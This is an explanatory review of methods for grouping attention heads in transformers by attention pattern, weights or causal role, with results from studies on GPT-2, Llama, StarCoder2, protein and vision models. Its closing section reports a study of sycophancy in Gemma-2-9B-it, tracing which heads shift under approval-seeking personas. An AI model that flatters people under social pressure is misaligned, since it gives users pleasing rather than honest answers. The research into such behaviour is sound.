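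Whether a head counts as an induction head can also depend on the text. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used random lists and varied how many tokens in a row matched the earlier passage. Head 1 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small scored below 0.3 when the match was short and above 0.7 when it was long, so with a cut-off of 0.3 it is an induction head on some lists and not on others. Head 5 in the same layer already scored 0.7 on short matches. When passages of ordinary text were altered so that only one token still matched, head 1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5 still scored 0.43.

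A rule detects only the attention patterns someone thought to look for, and in Llama 3 8B it leaves about 97 percent of the heads unlabeled. Clustering assigns every head to a group, including heads with nothing distinctive about them.

### Letting a network choose the features

Clustering on hand-picked features has a similar weakness, because it can't find differences that the features don't measure. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, by Katzy and colleagues, trains a network to find the features instead. The network learned from 72 million attention patterns produced by StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models. Katzy and colleagues gave these models 256-token stretches of Java code with a short piece missing, and trained the network only on patterns from cases where the model's prediction was correct.

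The network is a masked autoencoder, a design borrowed from image recognition. It treats each pattern as a 256 × 256 pixel picture, cuts it into squares, hides half of them and learns to fill in the hidden squares from the rest. To do that well, it has to capture the picture's overall layout in a list of 512 numbers, which becomes the description of the pattern.

Training the network on the raw attention weights didn't work because a few tokens take most of a head's attention, and they dominated the training error. Katzy and colleagues solved this by taking the logarithm of every weight. The gap between 0.9 and 0.09 is 90 times the gap between 0.01 and 0.001, but the two gaps are equal on a logarithmic scale because each is a factor of ten.

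Taking the logarithm keeps the attention weights in the same order but changes the sizes of the differences between them, so it changes how much each feature of the pattern counts toward similarity. A head that puts 98 percent of its attention on the first token and spreads the rest along a faint diagonal might be grouped with the vertical heads on the raw scale and with the diagonal heads on the logarithmic one. Which grouping is better depends partly on what the head writes when it attends to the tokens on the diagonal.

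Katzy and colleagues clustered attention patterns from 11 tasks, such as predicting a variable's name, a number, a closing bracket or the end of a line. One task was a control that used random tokens. With 10,000 inputs per task, each head produced 110,000 patterns, and the largest model produced 211 million. Comparing all of them would have taken too much computing, so they clustered each head's patterns separately. They reduced each pattern from 512 numbers to 8, then used an algorithm that looks for dense regions of points without needing a preset number of clusters.

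This procedure classifies each head's patterns separately. The third cluster in one head has no connection with the third cluster in another, so the results don't show whether two heads are of the same kind. They do show how varied each head's patterns are. Most heads in the smallest model had only a few clusters, while many later heads in the middle-sized one had a wide range, which suggests that some heads have several behaviors.

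Some patterns contained square blocks with bright diagonals, which Katzy and colleagues believe nobody had described before. The squares disappeared when the input was random tokens, so they may be a sign of meaningful computation. But two similar examples, with squares of different sizes, fell into different clusters. Katzy and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder, which responds to the whole picture instead of the motifs in it. Clustering each head's patterns separately may also explain the split, because no cluster could have contained both examples if they came from different heads.

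They next tested whether the clusters could predict if the model's answer was right. For each input, they recorded which cluster each head's pattern fell into and trained a classifier on this list. Half of the answers were right, so guessing would be 50 percent accurate. The classifier did slightly better for variable names, text strings and true-or-false values, at 55 to 60 percent, and reached just over 70 percent for ends of lines in the largest model.

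Finally, they ranked the heads by how strongly each one's clusters moved the classifier toward "right" or "wrong", and removed the most extreme ones by setting their outputs to zero. They tested the model on 1,000 inputs it had originally answered correctly and 1,000 it had not. Removing a small number of heads improved accuracy. The best result, for ends of lines in the largest model, was a net gain of 271 correct answers out of 2,000, or 13.6 percent. For text strings the best gain was 112. When they removed more heads, the model got all 2,000 inputs wrong. In the two smaller models this happened after they removed 100 to 400 heads, depending on the task. Accuracy declined gradually when they instead removed random heads or heads that the classifier had hardly used.

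The contrast with random removal is good evidence that the clusters help locate heads the model depends on. The gain may be smaller outside this test, where half of the answers were wrong by design, because a model that is usually right has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers that the same change could spoil.

Accuracy rose whether the removed heads were linked to right answers or to wrong ones, which is also odd. Katzy and colleagues suggest that removing heads settles a competition between circuits, but they leave that for others to test.

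### Clusters in protein and vision models

*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) clusters heads from across a whole model, but only after a causal test has excluded most of them. The paper studies ESM-3 and ESM-C, which predict missing amino acids in protein sequences. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, sometimes with mutations, and the models can use one copy to fill a gap in the other. To find the heads that matter for this task, the researchers used attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching. They selected 149 of the 1,152 heads in ESM-3 and 102 of the 648 in ESM-C.

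Pomerants and colleagues then looked at examples, saw three types of pattern and defined measurements to capture them. Some measurements concern attention, such as how constant the distance to the attended position is, or how strongly the head favors particular amino acids. Others concern output, such as whether the head promotes the amino acid it attends to, so the clusters don't depend on attention alone. In ESM-3, k-means produced three groups: 99 heads that attend at a fixed distance, 43 that favor certain amino acids and 7 induction heads. These groups match the three types the researchers had already seen, but the researchers had designed several of the measurements around those types. They acknowledge that their choice of measurements may have hidden other patterns.

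To choose the number of clusters, they used the silhouette score, among other measures. If $a$ is a head's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A value near 1 means that the head fits its cluster well, and a value near 0 means that it lies on the border between clusters. The average was highest with three clusters in ESM-3 and with two in ESM-C. Pomerants and colleagues still chose three for ESM-C because another measure, of how compact the clusters are, favored three, and because two clusters would have merged the fixed-distance heads with the amino-acid heads, which made less sense to them. The choice is reasonable for a readable description, but the match between the two models' groups results partly from it.

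In a vision model, the clusters barely separated. Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Lens*, studied two sizes of DINOv2, which divides an image into patches and treats them as tokens. For each of 50,000 photographs, they recorded the largest weight that each head gave to any patch when attending from the token that summarizes the image, then grouped heads whose values rose and fell together. The average silhouette stayed between 0.07 and 0.14 whether they used two clusters or ten, both on these photographs and on another set. The last few layers stood apart from the rest on both sets, but the finer groups differed between the two sets. Książek and colleagues call the clusters "weakly separated" and treat them as tendencies.

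The lack of clean groups may be partly due to the measurement, which records how sharply a head focuses but not where. Two heads that focus equally sharply on opposite corners of every image would look identical. But the heads may also vary continuously, in which case a better measurement wouldn't produce clean groups either. K-means and similar algorithms return as many clusters as the researcher requests, even if the data contain no distinct groups.

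### Grouping heads by their weights

Researchers can also group heads without running the model on any text, because a head's QK circuit is fixed once training ends. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the matrix $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, which singular value decomposition splits into separate directions. Each direction pairs a feature of the current token with a feature of another token, and has a strength called its singular value. The list of singular values is the matrix's spectrum.

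Yang and colleagues summarize the spectrum by its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that matter. If $p_k$ is the share of the total strength that belongs to direction $k$,

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

Three directions of equal strength give an effective rank of 3. Strengths of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.9, because one direction dominates.

The researchers label heads with a low effective rank "retrieval" heads and the others "streaming" heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, low-rank heads tended to attend further back in the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers let some heads attend only to the beginning of the text and the most recent tokens. Restricting low-rank heads soon destroyed the model's ability to find a passkey hidden in a long text, while restricting high-rank heads had little effect on it. The weights alone therefore partly predict both where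 a head attends and how restricting its attention affects the model.

This grouping also involves judgment, because Yang and colleagues set the dividing line by hand. In their main experiments, half of the heads count as retrieval heads, far more than under Wu and colleagues' copying test. The results also depend on how they summarize the spectrum. When they restricted half of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B according to effective rank, the model averaged 47.6 on a set of long-text tasks, close to its unrestricted score of 48.7. When they instead used stable rank, another summary of the same singular values, the average fell to 32.5, hardly better than the 30.9 from choosing heads at random.

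Singular values also don't specify the corresponding directions, so a head that matches names and a head that matches brackets could have the same spectrum. Even the spectrum of the scores a head computes on an actual text doesn't determine its attention pattern. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) constructs tables of scores that have identical singular values but turn into attention patterns with different singular values.

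### Cost, scale and comparison between models

One run of the largest StarCoder2 model yields the attention patterns of all 1,920 heads. Ablating each head separately would take another 1,920 runs on the same text. Attribution patching requires fewer runs, but it only estimates the effects. Training the autoencoder on 72 million patterns took less than 100 A100 GPU-hours. Grouping heads by their weights requires no runs.

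Researchers can also record attention patterns on any text, without choosing a task. To measure the effect of ablating a head, they must decide which answer to measure, and a head that is irrelevant to one task may be essential to another. Attention patterns are therefore a natural place to start with a model whose heads nobody has examined.

Attention patterns are easier to compare across models than the vectors that heads write. A pattern is always a table of tokens by tokens, whereas the vectors differ in length and meaning from one model to the next. Katzy and colleagues trained an autoencoder on patterns from one size of StarCoder2, and it could also reconstruct patterns from the other two sizes. Its error on those was at most about 0.010, compared with 0.007 to 0.008 on the size it was trained on. This is a fairly easy test, because all three models belong to one family.

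Models are harder to compare when they split the same text into different tokens, because their tables don't match token for token. The induction score avoids this problem because it depends only on which tokens repeat. Fittschen and colleagues used it on models that each had their own tokenizer, and *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) computed it for sequences of text tokens, speech tokens, and a mixture of both.

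## How are heads grouped by causal role?

To group heads by causal role, researchers change a head's output while the model does a task and measure how the answer changes. The result depends on what they substitute for the output and how they score the answer. The size of the effect shows how much the head matters to the task, but researchers need further experiments to find out what the head does.

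### What to put in a head's place

The simplest intervention is zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) credits the method to Paul Michel and colleagues, who removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time in 2019 and found that most removals made little difference.

Zero isn't a neutral value, though. A head's output on an input $x$ consists of its average output and a deviation from that average:

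$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Only $\delta(x)$ carries information about the particular input, but later layers may have come to rely on $\mu$ during training. Zero ablation removes both $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$, while mean ablation replaces the output with $\mu$ and so removes only $\delta(x)$.

The set of texts used to compute the average determines what the ablation removes. For sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Wang and colleagues averaged over versions with three unrelated names. Averaging over sentences like the original would have kept the signal that a name was repeated, because they all repeat a name.

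Resampling ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another, randomly chosen input. The head actually produces this vector, which may not be true of an average, but the vector carries information about the wrong input. If the other text was about Alice, the model may lose evidence for "Mary" and gain evidence for "Alice". Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss deletion and the gain spoofing, and argue that only deletion reflects a component's importance. They therefore search for the constant output that does the least damage. On the Mary-and-John task, this "optimal ablation" did 33 percent as much damage as mean ablation for the median component, 18 percent as much as resampling and 11 percent as much as zero ablation. By their reasoning, most of the harm from zero ablation came from the replacement value rather than the lost information.

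The ablation method also affects which components look important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a matched sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resampling ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. The choice of method may matter less for the most important heads. When *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for math word problems, arithmetic performance fell by about 60 percent with zero ablation and 55 percent with mean ablation.

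Zero ablation is still common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it for its main experiments and then repeats them with mean ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) defends it as a deliberately aggressive test and treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the head.

### Patching in both directions

Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a second prompt, which the researcher chooses to control what differs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in outputs from "The Louvre is in" reveals the components that deal with the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence reveals the ones that track the language. Neither experiment would find a component that only registers that the answer is a place, because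 the answer is a place for all three prompts.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) found two heads in GPT-2 that apparently respond to the presence of a number but not to which number it is. Corrupting the heads' input made the model less likely to continue a text with a number, but patching in their outputs from a text with a different number had no effect.

Patching can go in two directions. In noising, the researcher runs the model on a prompt it handles correctly and replaces a head's output with the one from a corrupted prompt, to test whether the head's normal output is necessary for the right answer. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts the head's output from the good prompt, to test whether that output is sufficient to restore the right answer.

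The two can disagree about the same head. Suppose that heads A and B both feed a third component, C, which produces the answer.

| Intervention | C needs both A and B | C needs only one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt A in a good run | answer breaks | no change |
| Restore A in a corrupted run | no change | answer returns |

A researcher would miss A in the right-hand column if they used only noising, and in the left-hand column if they used only denoising.

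The measured effect also depends on the metric. If a head adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, the answer's probability could rise from 1 to 7 percent or from 50 to 88 percent, depending on where it started. Accuracy may not change, because it only measures whether the right answer ranks first. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between the logits of the right answer and a chosen wrong one, which would rise by 2 in both cases. But this difference can also rise when a patch damages the model generally and lowers the wrong answer's logit, so they recommend checking the two logits separately.

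### Selecting function-vector heads

Todd and colleagues used denoising to find function-vector heads. Their prompts give examples of a task, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", where the model should answer "dirty". They made a corrupted version of each prompt by shuffling the outputs, so that "hot" might go with "small" and the examples no longer demonstrate the task.

They first averaged each head's output at the last token over intact prompts that the model had answered correctly. They then ran the model on a corrupted prompt twice, once normally and once with one head's output replaced by that average. If the right answer has a probability of 0.10 in the first run and 0.16 in the second, the head's indirect effect on that prompt is

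$$0.16 - 0.10 = 0.06$$

The effect is "indirect" because it measures how much of the examples' influence on the answer passes through the head. Averaging over a task's prompts, and then over tasks, gives the average indirect effect (AIE). If $E_t$ is a head's average effect on the corrupted prompts for task $t$, and there are $n$ tasks,

$$\text{AIE} = \frac{E_1 + E_2 + \cdots + E_n}{n}$$

If the head scores 0.06 on one antonym prompt and 0.02 on another, its average for antonyms is 0.04. If it has no effect on a second task, its AIE over the two tasks is 0.02.

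Todd and colleagues calculated the average indirect effect (AIE) of all 448 heads in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and took the top ten. For larger models they took more, up to 100 of the 5,120 heads in the largest Llama 2. They therefore selected a roughly fixed share of the heads, about 2 percent, rather than setting a minimum effect. *Causality ≠ Invariance* found that most heads have an AIE close to zero and a few have a much larger one. This makes the top of the list fairly clear, but the cut-off could still fall between two heads with nearly equal scores.

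Averaging also favors heads that help with many tasks. Yin and Steinhardt average over 37 tasks with 100 prompts each. A head that raised the probability of the right answer by 0.37 on one task and did nothing on the other 36 would have an AIE of 0.01.

To check their selection, Todd and colleagues added up the ten heads' average outputs on a task to form a single "function vector". They inserted it while GPT-J processed a word with no examples or instructions. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5 to 57.5 percent, counting only words that the model got right when given ten proper examples. The ten heads together therefore carry much of the information about which task to perform.

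### How much a head matters and what it does

Two heads that each have an effect of 0.06 on the antonym task may still do different things. One might carry the information that the answer is an opposite, and the other that it should be a single English word. *Causality ≠ Invariance* gives a reason to take this seriously. It inserted a function vector built from multiple-choice antonym prompts into an ordinary prompt about the word "salty", which raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points but hardly changed the probability of "sweet". The heads had carried the format of the prompts as well as the task, and their AIE scores couldn't distinguish between the two.

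In *Functional Analysis*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1975) proposed that a part's function is whatever it does that helps explain some capacity of the system containing it. He was arguing against the view that a part's function explains why the part exists. The heart functions as a pump in an explanation of how the body circulates blood. It also makes a noise, but the noise plays no part in that explanation.

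A function in this sense is always relative to a capacity. Cummins gives the example of an assembly line that makes several products, where one of a worker's skills may be irrelevant to the first product but be what she contributes to the second. Similarly, an attention head's causal role depends on which of the model's abilities we want to explain. A head may have one role in completing names and another in continuing a list.

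Cummins's account also requires more than identifying a head's effect on the output. Saying that a head raises the probability of the right antonym doesn't explain how the model finds antonyms. Cummins thought functional explanations were most valuable when the parts' abilities are simpler than the system's ability and different in kind, so that much of the explanation lies in how the parts are organized. By that standard, "antonym head" is a poor functional label and "copies the name it attends to" is a good one.

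A part can have a function without being necessary. A person's left kidney removes waste from the blood, although the right one can normally do the job alone. A researcher who removed one kidney at a time and only checked whether the blood stayed clean would conclude that neither kidney did anything.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues came close to this kind of explanation for the Mary-and-John task. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of such sentences, and the average difference is 3.56 logits. They worked backward from the answer and traced this ability to 26 heads, which they grouped into seven classes.

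Path patching was introduced to isolate the effect of one head (the sender) on one later component (the receiver). Ordinary patching can't isolate this effect, because changing one head also changes every later component that depends on it.

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save every head's output from both.
2. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output taken from the other version. Hold every other head at its original output, and record what the receiver would have received.
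3. Run the original sentence a last time, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver respond normally, and measure the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed in the second step blocks any route that passes through them. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) lets them change, so its scores include indirect routes and can't show that two heads communicate directly. When the receiver is the final residual stream, path patching measures the sender's direct effect on the answer. *Successor Heads* (2023) measures a direct effect more simply, by subtracting the head's output at the end of the model and adding the ablated output.

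The table lists the seven classes. In the notation that Wang and colleagues use, 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

| Class | Heads | How the researchers found them | What they do in this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | direct effect on the answer | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | direct effect in the wrong direction | lower the score of "Mary" |
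| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | effect on where name movers attend | steer name movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | effect on S-inhibition heads | signal where "John" first occurred |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | effect on S-inhibition heads | signal where "John" first occurred |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | effect on where induction heads attend | mark "went" as the word after "John" |
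| Backup name mover | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | direct effect once name movers are gone | replace the name movers |

Wang and colleagues found the heads by path patching, but they needed other evidence for the descriptions in the last column. On average, the name movers put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". To test whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers passed 1,000 name tokens through each head's OV circuit and checked whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens. It was more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. When the researchers reversed the sign of the output, the negative name movers scored 98 percent on the same test, compared with 12 percent for an average head. The researchers speculate that the negative name movers make the model less confident, which would limit the penalty for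 a wrong answer during training.

The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject, here "John") mostly attend to the second "John". Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". To test whether the heads pass on the name to avoid or its position, the researchers patched in outputs from sentences that changed only one of these. With a random name in place of "John", the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. Reversing the position information lowered it to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". The heads therefore use both signals, but mainly position.

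One step further back in the circuit, the classes depend on attention pattern as well as causal role. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find four heads that feed the S-inhibition heads, then divided them by attention pattern. Two attend from the second "John" to the first, and they called these duplicate-token heads. The other two attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John", and they called these induction heads. They later added three weaker heads to these classes. In this task the two classes do the same job. When the researchers altered only the position information in the two classes' combined output, the drop in logit difference was at least 88 percent as large as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Grouping by causal role alone would have given six classes instead of seven.

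The induction heads also show that a head's role depends on the task. On repeated random tokens, heads 5.5 and 6.9 act as ordinary induction heads. In this task, that behavior would promote "went", which doesn't help choose between two names. Instead, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John".

Effect sizes alone would not have separated the classes. In one test, the researchers kept only the circuit, removed all but one head of a class, and then measured the effect of removing that last head. Removing duplicate-token head 3.0 lowered the logit difference by 0.45, and removing previous-token head 2.2 lowered it by 0.44, although the two heads have different functions.

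### The backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, although they had expected the model to fail. They ran path patching again on the damaged model and found other heads that now had a large direct effect on the answer. They classed eight of these as backup name movers, choosing heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2 percent, a threshold they admit was arbitrary. Both negative name movers now had a weaker negative effect on "Mary", and the effect of one even became positive.

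They suggest that this redundancy came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards a model for working without them. Whatever the cause, backup heads make ablation understate the importance of the heads they replace. Heimersheim and Nanda cite another study in which other components compensated for about 70 percent of a removed component's contribution. The measured effect was therefore only about 30 percent of that contribution, although that is often still large enough to notice.

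The backup heads are also an odd class, because they share a role only after the name movers are removed. In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like weaker name movers, two attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both, and two attend mainly to "John". Grouping them by this behavior would split them up.

Wang and colleagues tested the whole account by replacing the output of every head outside the 26-head circuit with its average. The model kept 87 percent of the logit difference. The researchers also used the account to predict that, if the model avoids whichever name is repeated, mentioning Mary a second time would cause mistakes. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent, while an extra mention of John reduced mistakes to 0.4 percent. This is better evidence about what the heads do than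 another ablation would be, although the researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

However, removing some sets of heads affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 logits, so the full model must have ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

### Causal head gating

Path patching depends on pairs of matched sentences, which are hard to write for most tasks. Two algebra problems, for example, may share almost nothing that a researcher could hold constant. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) avoid pairs by learning a gate for each head, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. A gate of 1 leaves the output unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it. They train the gates to make the correct text as likely as possible while keeping the model's weights fixed.

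A gate near 1 is ambiguous, because the head may be useful or the task may simply give the gate no reason to close. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice, starting from the same initial fit, with a small added pressure controlled by $\lambda$. They minimize

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h})$$

The first term measures how badly the gated model predicts the correct text $y$ after a prompt $x$. In the second, $\sigma^{-1}$ is a function that increases as a gate opens, limited so that the second term can't outweigh the first. A positive $\lambda$ pushes gates open and gives the values $G^+$, while a negative one pushes them closed and gives $G^-$. The gate of a useful head stays open in both cases and the gate of a harmful head stays closed, but the gate of a head that makes no difference is open in $G^+$ and closed in $G^-$.

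Three invented heads show how the scores work.

| | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Facilitating: $G^-$ | Interfering: $1-G^+$ | Irrelevant: $G^+(1-G^-)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | **0.90** | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Head 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.90** | 0.10 |
| Head 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.90** |

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, one of them trained to follow instructions. They used math, commonsense and syntax tasks, and repeated each fit with ten random seeds. On syntax and commonsense, about 64 percent of heads scored at least 0.5 for irrelevance and about 26 percent for facilitation. On math, 53 percent were facilitating, perhaps because solving a problem in several steps requires more of the model.

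One check of the scores started from the $G^+$ gates and went through the heads in order of score, comparing the model with each head fully on and fully off. As the labels imply, removing facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, removing irrelevant heads changed little, and removing interfering heads made the correct text more likely until none were left. But the remaining heads kept their fitted gates, so the check confirms the labels in the setting that produced them, not in the unmodified model.

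The labels varied widely between seeds. Across the tasks, 84 percent of heads scored at least 0.5 for facilitation or interference in at least one seed, but far fewer did so in all ten. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Task | Facilitating in all seeds | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in all seeds | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% | 0–0.2% | 51–59% |
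| Commonsense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% | 0–0.6% | 22–56% |
| Math | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% | 0.1–1.3% | 14–47% |

Some heads received opposite labels. In the smallest model, 72 percent of heads facilitated syntax in at least one seed and 57 percent interfered with it in at least one. These add up to 129 percent, so at least 29 percent must have done both. Nam and colleagues infer that several overlapping sets of heads can each do the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active.

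They also compared the gates with activation patching. In the instruction-trained model, heads with an unusually high AIE had higher facilitation scores than the rest. Each head's score was its best from ten fits, which is a lenient measure, but it was applied to all heads.

A variant of the method reveals slightly more about what the heads do by fitting one set of gates to preserve one version of a task and destroy another. Nam and colleagues used the six tasks that Todd and colleagues had focused on, in one version with ten examples and another with a written instruction and a single example. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth. When the gates were fitted to destroy the ten-example version, accuracy on that version of the sixth task fell to zero, while the instruction version held up well for three of the six tasks. When they were fitted to destroy the instruction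 version instead, the ten-example version held up for four.

The separation wasn't always clean. For turning singular nouns into plurals, gates that destroyed performance on the instruction version lowered accuracy on the ten-example version only from 98 to 92 percent. But accuracy on the instruction version fell from 98 to 21 percent with gates that destroyed performance on the ten-example version. Some heads probably help with both versions, for instance by producing the plural once the model has worked out the task, but the gates can't show which ones.

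## Do heads that attend alike do the same work?

Heads that attend alike can do different work, because an attention pattern doesn't show what a head writes. Suppose three heads process "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Heads A and B put 0.9 of their attention on "Mary" and 0.1 on "John", while head C does the reverse. Head A raises each name's score by 2 logits per unit of attention, and heads B and C lower it by the same amount. Heads A and C therefore both favor "Mary" over "John" by 1.6 logits, while head B favors "John" by 1.6.

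| Head | Attention to "Mary" | Attention to "John" | Effect on "Mary" | Effect on "John" | Effect on Mary's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | +1.8 | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.8 | −0.2 | −1.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.2 | −1.8 | +1.6 |

Heads A and B attend alike, but A and C have the same effect on the answer. Removing either A or C would cut Mary's lead by 1.6, while removing B would increase it by 1.6. B and C could also be grouped together, because both lower the score of whatever they attend to. In a sentence where all three heads attended to the same name, A would raise that name's score and B and C would lower it, so the grouping of A with C depends on the sentence.

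### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

The name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small are real heads that differ as A and B do. McDougall and colleagues found that one of the negative heads, 10.7, does copy suppression on ordinary web text. It attends back to a word that the model is about to repeat and lowers that word's score. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the model leans toward predicting a second "Adobe", and the head suppresses it, which makes the correct word, "passwords", more likely.

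The researchers used the head's weights to test its OV and QK circuits separately. They passed each token in the vocabulary through the OV circuit, and for 84.7 percent of tokens, the same token was among the ten whose scores fell most. They then used the QK circuit to find which token the head would attend to if the model were predicting a given token, and for 95.7 percent of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token itself.

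To find out how much of the head this account covers, they built an ablation that deletes everything else. It keeps the head's output only from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model is predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowers the token's own score. If $D_{\text{partial}}$ is how far this ablation moves the model's predictions, and $D_{\text{full}}$ is how far they move when the head's whole direct effect is replaced by its average, then

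$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{partial}}}{D_{\text{full}}}$$

Copy suppression explained 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the model's predictions. For example, if ablating the whole head moved the predictions by 0.100 and ablating everything except copy suppression moved them by 0.023, copy suppression would explain 77 percent of the effect. Restricting only where the head attends preserved 95.2 percent of the effect, while restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1 percent. Most of the unexplained effect therefore comes from what the head writes.

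Name movers attend to "Mary" because other heads steer them away from "John", while negative name movers attend to "Mary" because the name movers have already raised its score. When McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers, the negative heads attended to "Mary" less and suppressed it less, which accounted for 39 percent of the model's recovery. The similarity in attention between the two kinds of head therefore depends on the rest of the model being intact.

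Olsson and colleagues found heads in larger models that search for a repeated sequence, as induction heads do, but lower the score of the token that came next instead of raising it. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 ranked highest both on this "anti-induction" and on suppressing names. An induction score based only on attention would put anti-induction heads in the same class as induction heads.

Such opposites seem uncommon, since McDougall and colleagues focus on only two negative heads among the 144 in GPT-2 small. They found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker cases in Pythia, a family of open models for studying training. Classifying heads without looking at their outputs would misplace only a few this way, but it would get the sign of those heads' effect wrong.

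### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about attention before anyone named these heads. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) asked whether attention weights reveal which words led a model to its prediction. Much of the dispute concerned LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text word by word. These LSTMs used a single layer of attention to weigh the words for tasks such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

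Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often failed to correlate with gradient-based importance, which measures how much a small change to a word would change the prediction. They could also often shuffle a trained model's attention weights, or find very different ones, without changing the prediction much. They argued that the original weights don't explain a prediction if other weights would have produced the same one.

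Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first finding but disputed the second. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, so no trained model had produced the alternatives. The classifier also reduced each film review, which averaged 179 tokens, to one number, so it was no surprise that many sets of weights gave the same result.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to copy the original model's predictions while attending to different words. For film reviews, one such model scored 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, even though its attention differed substantially. But the attention weights learned this way usually worked poorly in other models. A simpler model scored 0.700 when it used them to weight words, compared with 0.905 using the original weights and 0.863 using equal weights. The original weights evidently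 favored useful words, even though the original model could have predicted about as well without them.

They concluded that the answer depends on whether people want a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, or a faithful one, which describes what the model used. Kadem and Zheng see this dispute as one reason researchers moved from inspecting attention to removing heads.

The dispute was about words in small classifiers, so it is only indirectly relevant to classifying transformer heads. Its most relevant result is that models with different attention can make the same predictions, much as heads A and C attend to different names but have the same effect.

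### The head whose attention shifted most

*Gotta Catch them all*, the study of sycophancy, found a mismatch within one transformer, Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. The researchers gave the model 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a respected doctor praising a patient who has doubts about her treatment. The model had to respond as someone who wants harmony, someone who wants approval, someone who fears conflict, or a balanced person. The researchers then compared each head's attention under the three sycophantic personas with its attention under the balanced one.

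Head 12 in layer 26 shifted its attention the most under all three personas, but removing it barely changed the output. Someone using changes in attention to find the cause of sycophancy would have started with the wrong head.

However, no single head mattered much in this experiment. Even removing all ten heads that the researchers considered most important had at most 4.4 percent of the effect of removing the full layer. Some of these heads also compensated for each other. Head 12's small effect is therefore less distinctive than it seems.

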